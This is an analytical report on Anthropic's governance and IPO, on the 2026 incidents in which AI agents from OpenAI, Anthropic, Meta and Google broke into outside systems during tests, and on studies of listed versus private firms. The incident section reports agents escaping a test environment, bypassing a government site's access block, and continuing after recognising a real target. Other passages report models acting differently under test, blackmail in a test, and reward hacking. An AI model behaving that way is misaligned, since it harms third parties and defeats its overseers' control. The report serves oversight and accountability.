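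Some way to overrule the trustees is probably necessary, because they might be foolish or corrupt, and nobody else elects them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, but it did not say how large. In October 2026, loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter, which allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Investors got a clearer answer from the prospectus, which included special votes for founders and employees. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several groups have to agree.

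Anthropic designed this structure partly to avoid OpenAI's troubles. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried customers and investors in November 2023 that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He had a point, because the trustees cannot abruptly dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. Asked by TheWrap whether a similar crisis could happen there, she said, "Yes, I think we could." Adding the founder share and the condition on the seventh seat has made such a crisis less likely, but it has also made it harder for the directors chosen by the trustees to stop the founders when they should.

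### What the prospectus revealed

Most of the new information in the prospectus concerned money and control. Before October, the public did not know exactly how the founders' votes worked, how much Anthropic had promised its cloud suppliers, or whether it was profitable. The prospectus reported an operating profit of $1.0 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year was mostly an accounting effect of its rising value, which increased the recorded cost of notes that investors could exchange for its shares.

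The changes between drafts also suggest what concerned the SEC's staff. Anthropic removed a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and added several warnings about its revenue figures, including one that they counted customers who broke its usage policy and were later cut off. Legal 500, which compared the drafts before the SEC's letters were public, infers that the staff asked for these changes. The changes made Anthropic's account of its business more accurate, as the rules intend. None of the edits Legal 500 identifies changed what Anthropic said about the dangers of its models.

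Anthropic gave investors a long list of safety risks. It warned that it might fail to stop its models from causing harm, and that models outside its control might resort to blackmail. Anyone who had followed its research would already have known much of this. In 2025 it had published tests in which a Claude model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

The warnings about supervision matter more, because they describe how the company now works. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, designs experiments, evaluates new models and carries out safety audits. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that Claude might behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it, try to get around safeguards, or act in ways that human reviewers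 cannot assess in time. If so, the test results that reach the board may look better than they should, and a director chosen by the trust would have no independent way to tell.

Anthropic also warned that insurance might not cover a catastrophe. An insurer covering such a loss would have to estimate its likelihood and could demand safeguards before issuing a policy. If no insurer will sell that cover, Anthropic lacks a check that most hazardous industries have, and victims could recover no more than the company itself could pay.

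The article in The Korea Times nevertheless argues that going public could help safety, because investors now have a reason to ask whether the company can control its agents. They can ask, for example, about four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Investors can also sue over a material error in the prospectus more easily than over one in the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models.

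### The pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the abilities of its models. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. For more than two years this was probably the best-known safety commitment by any AI developer.

Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks from its models.

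A promise to pause only when well ahead will seldom apply, because the leading developers are usually within a few months of one another. The company still has a serious argument for the change. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, its rivals would set the pace, and it would lose both the revenue that pays for its safety research and its influence over the industry. thezvi finds the same reasoning in the prospectus. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

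The change also showed that the trust had little power to hold Anthropic to a promise. Under the company's rules, the board consults the trustees before approving changes to the policy but does not need their agreement. Directors appointed by the trust were not yet a majority in February. The trustees raised no objection in public.

In a speech on listing day, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over each model. He may mean it, and the founder share protects him if he does. But nine months earlier the company had withdrawn its written pledge to pause, and a speech binds it much less than the old policy did.

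### Who the trustees are

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees now select new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Stokel-Walker quotes Frazier calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust has included people who know a lot about AI risk, such as Paul Christiano, who was one of its first members and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. More recent trustees have other strengths. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has worked mainly in global health. Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. The trust looks to thezvi like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

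The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which does not require them to read test results. But the directors they have chosen are not safety specialists either. In October they were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry that must show its products are safe before selling them. None of the three could question Anthropic's researchers as closely as Christiano or Zico Kolter could question OpenAI's.

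The trustees are barred from having a financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect are not. Hastings held 9,410 shares before the IPO, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express. He would not profit personally from the fund's shares. Directors of listed companies usually own some stock, and these holdings are much smaller than the founders', but they still give the people who vote on a release something to gain from it.

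Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) that an effective overseer should be able to make binding decisions, control its own membership and funding, apply standards that the company cannot change for convenience, and publish its reasoning. The trust partly meets the membership condition but falls short on most of the others. It cannot bind the company on a release, it does not publish reasons for its choices, and Anthropic has rewritten the safety policy by which outsiders judged it. Meta's Oversight Board does not show that these conditions would work for dangerous products, because it rules on posts and not on what Meta builds.

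### Seven founders instead of one

Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that its founders share power more than Musk or Zuckerberg does. Four of the seven founders could outvote Amodei, and could replace him as a director if he held one of the shareholders' seats. Nobody at SpaceX or Meta can do that to Musk or Zuckerberg. The seven left OpenAI together, have stayed together for more than five years, and have pledged most of their equity to charity.

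*Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, a column published by NDTV, argues the opposite, that the founders are too close to check one another. Former employees told the columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk when talking to colleagues. All seven founders hold similar stakes, two are brother and sister, and the others are executives or senior researchers in the company Amodei runs. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the IPO, worth roughly $280 million at the offer price, and most of their wealth remains in the company.

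This criticism seems right about shared mistakes. Seven people might well stop a colleague who became reckless or dishonest, but they are much less likely to notice an error they all make, such as believing that building powerful AI quickly is safer than leaving it to "least cautious actors". Anthropic has used that phrase to justify its work on self-improving AI. The trust ought to include people who doubt that building quickly is safer, but Anthropic has a say in who joins it.

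The founders' control will end when their share lapses, which happens once fewer than three of them remain. Class E shares expire at the same time, and on thezvi's reading the trust will then run Anthropic. KSL reports that the board will also become staggered at that point, with only some directors facing election each year, so investors could not quickly replace the directors they elect.

The trust would then be much stronger than it is today, because the founders would no longer have a majority of the votes to oppose it with. That could easily take decades, since Amodei was 43 at the listing and at least five of the seven founders would have to leave. Anthropic expects AI to transform the world well before then. If it is right, the founders will still hold most of the votes when the company makes its most dangerous decisions.

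## The AI agent intrusions of 2026: who disclosed what, and when

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, were publicly traded, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still private. All four had break-ins that began with the same contractor's mistake, and the companies learned of these within about a week of one another, so their responses are unusually easy to compare.

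The two private companies announced those break-ins themselves, while the two listed companies confirmed theirs only after the press found out. But the private companies were not consistently more open, since OpenAI said nothing publicly for six weeks about a break-in at an Australian government website.

### What the agents did

The attack on Hugging Face was probably the most serious. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed-off environment, with some safeguards switched off. The agents reached the internet, looked for material that would help them pass the test, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they copied four private collections of code.

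OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside the company, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' behaviour was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Boeing's directors had a similar problem. No disclosure rule solves it, because a company cannot publish what its leaders do not know.

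The Australian break-in happened in June, when OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. A statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked the agent from some of the data it requested, and the agent got around the block. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but apparently no patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

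Most of the other cases involved Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking skills for several developers. In its exercises, a model must retrieve hidden information from an invented company's network. Irregular's test machines had internet access they should not have had, and some of the invented companies shared names with real ones, so models attacked real organisations.

The harm varied. In the worst of three cases that Anthropic described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data, and carried on after recognising in its written reasoning that the target was real. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's model made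 changes inside the company it entered. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company, and did no damage.

### The dates

Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time. A dash marks a date that is not established.

| Case | Break-in | Company knew | Told victim or government | Public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
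| OpenAI: Medicare website | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI: Irregular test | – | Late July | – | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (reached two) | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth case | – | – | – | September, from Anthropic |
| Meta: one company | – | Late July | – | By 5 August, from The Information, then Meta |
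| Google: three companies | May | Late July | – | 18 September, from the *Wall Street Journal*, then Google |

The "late July" date comes from Irregular, which told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all the relevant developers by then. Anthropic says that it told Irregular about the faulty connection on 27 July and that neither company had known of it before Anthropic's review. If so, Meta and Google probably heard between 27 and 31 July. The delays below use that range.

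| Case | Break-in to company knowing | Knowing to telling victim | Knowing to public learning who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 7 days | Same day | 1 day |
| OpenAI: Medicare website | 54 days | 29 days | 43 days |
| OpenAI: Irregular test | – | – | About a week |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Up to about 4 months | 3 days | 6 days |
| Meta: one company | – | – | About a week |
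| Google: three companies | 2 to 3 months | – | About 7 weeks |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from the Medicare break-in to OpenAI's notice. That is one day more than the table implies, apparently because the article uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the notice.

Meta acknowledged its Irregular case as quickly as OpenAI did, although a news outlet had reported Meta's first. Google took much longer than the others in that group. OpenAI's silence about Medicare lasted almost as long as Google's, and it ended because the Australian government spoke publicly about the breach. The government caused some of that delay. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, according to Information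 Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. An official in charge of the response also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

The companies also differed in how much they disclosed. OpenAI eventually published a long technical account of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic explained how each of its three models had behaved. Meta issued a short statement and promised a full account once it had the facts. Google declined to name the version of Gemini involved.

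### Why securities law may not have required disclosure

Since December 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to report a material cyberattack within four days of deciding that it is material, and to make that decision without unreasonable delay. But the rule covers only unauthorised events on or through a company's own systems that endanger those systems or the information on them. When Gemini entered three other companies' systems, Alphabet's own systems and data were apparently not in danger. If the victims had been listed, they would have had more reason to report the intrusions than Alphabet did.

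If OpenAI had been listed, it would have come closer to having to report the event, because its agents took over part of its own research systems before they attacked Hugging Face. It would have had to judge whether the event was material.

Alphabet could easily have concluded that its break-ins were not material. If each of the three had cost it $10 million in compensation and legal fees, the $30 million total would be about 0.02% of its $132 billion profit for 2025. Accountants often start by asking whether an amount exceeds 5% of profit, which for Alphabet would be $6.6 billion. But the SEC also tells companies to consider their reputation and the chance of an official investigation. By September the industry's break-ins had helped prompt calls for a general slowdown in AI development, so some investors would surely have wanted to know about Gemini's.

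A listed company does not always have to disclose material news at once, because US law has no general rule that it must publish everything investors would want to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a company's silence under the main anti-fraud rule unless the silence makes something the company did say misleading.

Alphabet has been caught by that exception before. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and decided not to tell the public. Alphabet's next quarterly reports told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, Alphabet's shares fell, and investors sued. An appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021, partly because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has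 come true. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The Gemini case would be harder to bring, because the intrusions exposed no data belonging to Google's own users and the sums at stake look much smaller.

Neither listed company appears to have first revealed its break-in in a filing. Alphabet (2026) announced its second-quarter results on 22 July, probably a few days before it heard from Irregular. Meta (2026) announced its own on 29 July, a week before it confirmed its break-in, and named "security breaches" in a general list of risks. Journalists reported both companies' break-ins as new, so any earlier filing had evidently not revealed them. The next quarterly reports were not due until the autumn, when investors would have learned little from a mention that newspapers had not already reported.

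### What state AI laws required

California's AI safety law has a reporting duty of its own, which applies equally to listed and private developers. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

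- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
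- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in the 2026 break-ins, so only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. The Hugging Face attack is the best candidate. During a test of hacking, not escape, OpenAI's agents evaded the company's controls and passed messages to one another through an unintended channel. But OpenAI could reply that evading a control is not deceiving the developer, or that the episode did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. The other cases are weaker candidates because the internet connection was already open in the Irregular cases, and the controls the agent evaded in the Medicare case belonged to the Australian government.

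The law would also have done little to inform the public, because the reports are confidential and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by about 15 August if it had covered the Medicare case. But these laws make developers report to a state, not to the victim. Data breach laws generally don't require the intruder to notify anyone either, because they put that duty on whoever holds the personal data.

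This gap matters because most of the victims did not know what had happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Was listing the reason?

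The Irregular cases come closest to a fair test because they involved the same contractor and the same fault. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their cases voluntarily, and Meta and Google did not. We would expect this if being publicly traded makes companies more secretive, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or a fall in the share price.

Four companies are far too few to establish this. If listing made no difference and two of the four were always going to disclose voluntarily, those two would both be the private companies one time in six by chance. Meta confirmed its case within about a week. If that counts as prompt, Google is the only slow one, and there was an even chance that a single slow company would be one of the two listed ones. The comparison also leaves out any break-in that a developer found and kept quiet about. If private companies hide more of their cases, or search for them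 less carefully, they would look better in this table than they should.

Severity explains some of the difference in disclosure. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google said its case did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped. It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. The comparison is weak, since participants in a bug bounty have permission. Google did tell the three victims and federal authorities, so those who most needed to act could. Severity doesn't explain Meta's case, because its model reportedly altered the victim's systems. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic described a case in which its model had stopped on its own.

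Reputation probably matters more. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it would have had a lot to lose if a newspaper had found its break-ins first. Its announcement also let it say that its problems were less alarming than OpenAI's, because its models had used an open connection rather than broken out of a sealed test. Google and Meta depend much less on a reputation for AI safety.

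The prospect of listing may also have encouraged openness. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in July, but both had filed confidentially for an IPO in June. A company preparing a prospectus has good reason to disclose bad news early, because securities law makes it easy for investors to sue over what the prospectus omits.

OpenAI's own conduct is probably the best evidence that something other than being publicly listed influenced how quickly companies disclosed. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it worked out what had happened, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Its owners and directors were essentially the same in both cases, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains. OpenAI could not have kept that attack secret, and it had much less reason to hurry to tell Australia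 about a break-in that nobody had noticed.

OpenAI's public disclosure also led to others. It prompted Anthropic to start checking 141,006 of its own test runs, which revealed break-ins dating back to April. Anthropic's discovery then led Irregular to warn the other developers. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, some of these break-ins might still be unknown. Most of the benefit went to people outside OpenAI, which is one reason a company may disclose too little when disclosure is voluntary. Google's silence did less harm in this respect because Irregular had already alerted the other developers.

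### Consequences for the companies

Investors had little visible reaction. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time. Press reports of the Meta and Google cases mention neither a drop in the share price nor an investor lawsuit. Without a drop, investors would find it hard to show that a company's silence had cost them money, even if the danger to others was serious.

Governments reacted more strongly, and mostly to OpenAI. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack. California sued in November.

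An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission's broader investigation covered OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the break-ins did not prompt it, though they may have given investigators more to examine.

Australia's response produced the clearest change in behaviour. Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said OpenAI had wanted to establish the facts first, and that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter to raise with their counterparts. That is believable, but OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning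 in August and the details later.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also told the inquiry OpenAI had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions" and would support a legal duty to report. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for more. When it found another intrusion, this time affecting the New South Wales government, it told the state within 48 hours. New monitoring made that possible, and the public criticism probably helped too.

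An Australian government taskforce is considering whether the Medicare break-in was a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 23 November, at a senator's request, the minister responsible for the Medicare website released almost 100 pages of official emails and messages about the case. The public can now use them to follow the case almost hour by hour, including the government's own delays. Nobody outside Google has a comparable record of what the company did between late July and 18 September.

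## What studies of listed and private companies find

Four AI developers are too few to show whether listing changes how a company treats outsiders. Economists have compared hundreds or thousands of companies in other industries, and their results lean slightly against listing. The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to list, so those that do may already have differed from the rest. The best evidence in favour of listing comes from mining, where a duty to put safety records in financial reports seems to have reduced injuries.

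### Pollution

Greenhouse gases are a useful test because nearly all the harm from a company's emissions falls on others. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) combines US companies' accounts with Environmental Protection Agency records for 2007 to 2016. It splits private companies into independent ones and those backed by private-equity firms, which buy businesses to resell at a profit.

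The study found that independent private companies emitted about 33% less than listed ones, after adjusting for industry, state, size, debt and equipment. Among the heaviest emitters, the gap was 72%. Independent companies were also less likely to incur EPA penalties, though this result weakened when each private company was paired with a similar listed one. Companies backed by private equity polluted about as much as listed companies. Pressure from investors who want a financial return may therefore matter more than whether the shares trade on an exchange. If so, a private AI developer with billions from outside investors would probably behave much like a listed one.

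The study has serious limits. Only about a tenth of the companies with emissions data were private, and the most common kind of private energy company was a customer-owned cooperative, which is a poor guide to OpenAI or Mistral. The result also depends on the statistical adjustments. Without them, listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue than independent private ones.

Theoretical predictions are also mixed. Shive and Forster cite a model by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales in which listed companies drift away from ethical choices because each of their many investors feels little responsibility. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts that small shareholders will vote for less pollution, because preventing it costs them little profit and they breathe the same air as everyone else.

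That second argument holds only if shareholders own very little stock. The $50 billion of expected harm in the earlier example comes to $6.25 each when spread evenly over 8 billion people. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion and never pays for the harm, a shareholder with about $940 of stock gains the same amount from the $10 billion profit. Anyone with more stock than that would favour making that profit on selfish grounds.

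### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Stock analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and a company that falls short often sees its share price drop. Managers who expect to fall just short can sometimes meet the forecast by working staff harder or spending less.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts leads to more worker injuries. They used injury records from individual US workplaces to compare companies that met or just beat forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, a workplace-safety publication, the data ran from 2002 to 2011, and about one worker in 24 was injured at the first group of companies, compared with one in 27 at the others, which makes the first group's rate about 12% higher. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads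 and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include safety training.

All the companies in this comparison were listed, so it cannot show that private companies are safer. Companies that just hit their targets may also have had unusually busy years. But we would expect this pattern if managers cut corners when a small saving decides whether they hit a forecast.

Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, especially those with weak internal governance. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. These findings are compatible with Caskey and Ozel's, since analysts can ask useful questions and still publish forecasts that managers may cut corners to meet.

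How a company pays its managers may add to the pressure. In *Production and externalities*, Chen and Wittry (2026) study harmful practices that regulators struggle to observe. They use four decades of data on coal mines, including mines that passed from private to listed ownership (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Corporate Governance Shapes Social Costs*, 2025). *Production and externalities* reports that owners who find managers costly to monitor rely more on performance pay, which can encourage harmful production. The stock options that Meta gave its executives in 2026 are an extreme example of such pay.

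### Investment and innovation

Safety research, like other long-term investment, costs money now and may not pay off for years. If listing makes companies short-sighted, they might neglect it.

John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) compared private US companies with listed ones of similar size in the same industries between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year, against 3.7% at the listed ones, and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react sharply to earnings news, which suggests that short-term pressure was at least part of the cause.

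This finding is disputed. Most private companies are small, so the listed companies they were compared with were also small, and much smaller than Alphabet. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used US tax returns, which cover companies much more fully, and found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research and development. There is little sign that being listed makes large AI developers underinvest. Meta, for example, kept spending heavily on AI after that spending caused its shares to fall.

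Shai Bernstein (2015) dealt with selection more convincingly. He studied about 1,800 innovative US companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003. Fewer than one in five withdrew and stayed private. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because companies may withdraw when their prospects are poor. Bernstein therefore used the movement of the Nasdaq in the two months after each filing. A fall in the market makes a company more likely to withdraw, but it has very little to do with the quality of its research. This let him estimate the effect of listing from the differences in listing that were due to market movements.

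Companies that went public produced about as many patents as they otherwise would have, but later patents cited those patents about 40% less, which suggests the inventions were less original. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from others.

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and these companies were far smaller than Anthropic. Still, the departures matter for safety because a developer depends on experienced researchers to notice problems and object to a risky release. Anthropic's staff can now sell shares that were hard to sell before. Some may leave, and others may speak more freely because they no longer need the job.

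Nobody can yet repeat Bernstein's method with AI developers. Anthropic listed in 2026 and OpenAI waited, but Altman gave safety as a reason for waiting, so any later difference between the companies could come from the listing or from whatever made them choose differently.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

After the 2010 explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine, Senator Jay Rockefeller added a mine-safety disclosure requirement to the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. Mine owners that report to the SEC must now include serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a separate report within four business days of an imminent danger order from an inspector.

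*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to 151 owners that reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. It measured how much more safety improved at the first group after the law took effect, to exclude any improvement common to all mines. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

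The mine regulator had been publishing the same records on its website since 2000, so the gains came from putting already public information where investors would see it. When a company reported an imminent danger order, its shares fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Investors reacted more strongly to citations in company filings than to those that appeared only on the regulator's website.

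Public anger after the explosion might have put more pressure on SEC-registered owners than on others, regardless of the law. Christensen and colleagues found that safety at the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade before the law. A 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, produced no such difference. These checks make the result fairly credible. But Massey was a listed company, so its disaster may have drawn particular attention to listed owners.

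This is the strongest evidence that a securities-law duty can protect people who own no shares. But mining already had much that AI lacks.

| In mining | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Citations, injuries and deaths, which anyone can count | No agreed measure of how safe a developer is |
| Government inspectors, who must visit surface mines twice a year and underground mines four times | Mostly outside testers whom developers invite |
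| The same items for every mine | Model cards and risk reports that each developer designs |

The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) sets out what mine owners must report. According to the law firm Ogletree, they must report it separately for each mine, using the mine safety regulator's identification numbers. Investors can therefore compare owners' safety records, but nobody can compare Anthropic's and Google's accounts of their safety testing in this way.

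The inspectors probably matter most. Mine owners cannot reduce their citations by looking for fewer hazards, because inspectors do the looking. But the number of times OpenAI reports losing control of its agents depends on how closely it monitors them. If every developer had to publish its own count, the most careless developers might report the fewest incidents.

Outside testing could help fill the gap. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched in December 2026. Among other things, it measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, against 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models did best on a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Gray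 Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. However, Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, so investors would want someone else to confirm the results.

A count would also be less informative in AI. Mines have enough minor injuries for a change in safety to show up within a few years. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, without any sign of it in the earlier figures. Developers could count near misses, such as escapes from test environments, but nobody yet knows how well these predict a disaster.

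### Foundations and care homes

Foundations, rather than ordinary investors or a founder, control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, which are both listed. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations kept their managers longer, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. This suggests that foundations are patient owners, but a founder may be more willing to give a foundation a company that is already stable. Survival also benefits the company itself, and is weak evidence of how it treats outsiders.

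Bosch, the German engineering company, separates financial ownership from control, somewhat as Anthropic does. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its shares, while a separate trust with almost no financial stake holds most of the votes. German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million in 2019 for lax supervision after it supplied components whose software carmakers used to cheat emissions tests. This one case shows that the structure does not always prevent misconduct, though it cannot show that such companies behave worse than others.

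Care homes provide better evidence about harm, because many non-profit and for-profit homes do the same work. Vikram Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies, mostly from the US and Canada. Every statistically significant difference favoured non-profit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three, while the rest had mixed results. In the pooled results, non-profit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and the odds of a resident having pressure sores were about 9% lower. Differences in the use of restraints and in failed inspections were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Non-profit homes may attract different residents, which most of the studies could only partly allow for.

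Atul Gupta and colleagues (2024) estimated that private-equity ownership of US nursing homes raised short-stay patients' risk of death by about 11%. They used how far patients lived from each home to separate the effect of its owner from differences between patients. As in the pollution study, being private did not protect outsiders from owners with a strong interest in profit.

Families find it hard to judge the quality of care, much as the public finds it hard to judge a model's safety. In both cases, it helps if the owner has less to gain from cutting corners. But OpenAI, unlike a care home, could not operate without raising billions of dollars from investors.

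### Scores for AI developers' safety frameworks

Twelve AI developers had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The highest and lowest scores both went to private companies, Anthropic (34%) and the Canadian developer Cohere (8%).

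The median score for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated risk executive, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a related role and scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, although every US-listed company has auditors for its accounts.

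Under many frameworks, the developer "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the state would struggle to show that a developer had violated a promise to consider something. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful developer with a thin document would score lower than a careless one with a good document.

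### The AI Safety Index, sorted by ownership

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave seven outside experts evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on nine developers. The experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

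| Developer | Ownership on 3 June 2026 | Overall score | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private, with a trust | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | Private, under a non-profit | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Listed, through Alphabet | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | Listed | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | 0.88 | F |
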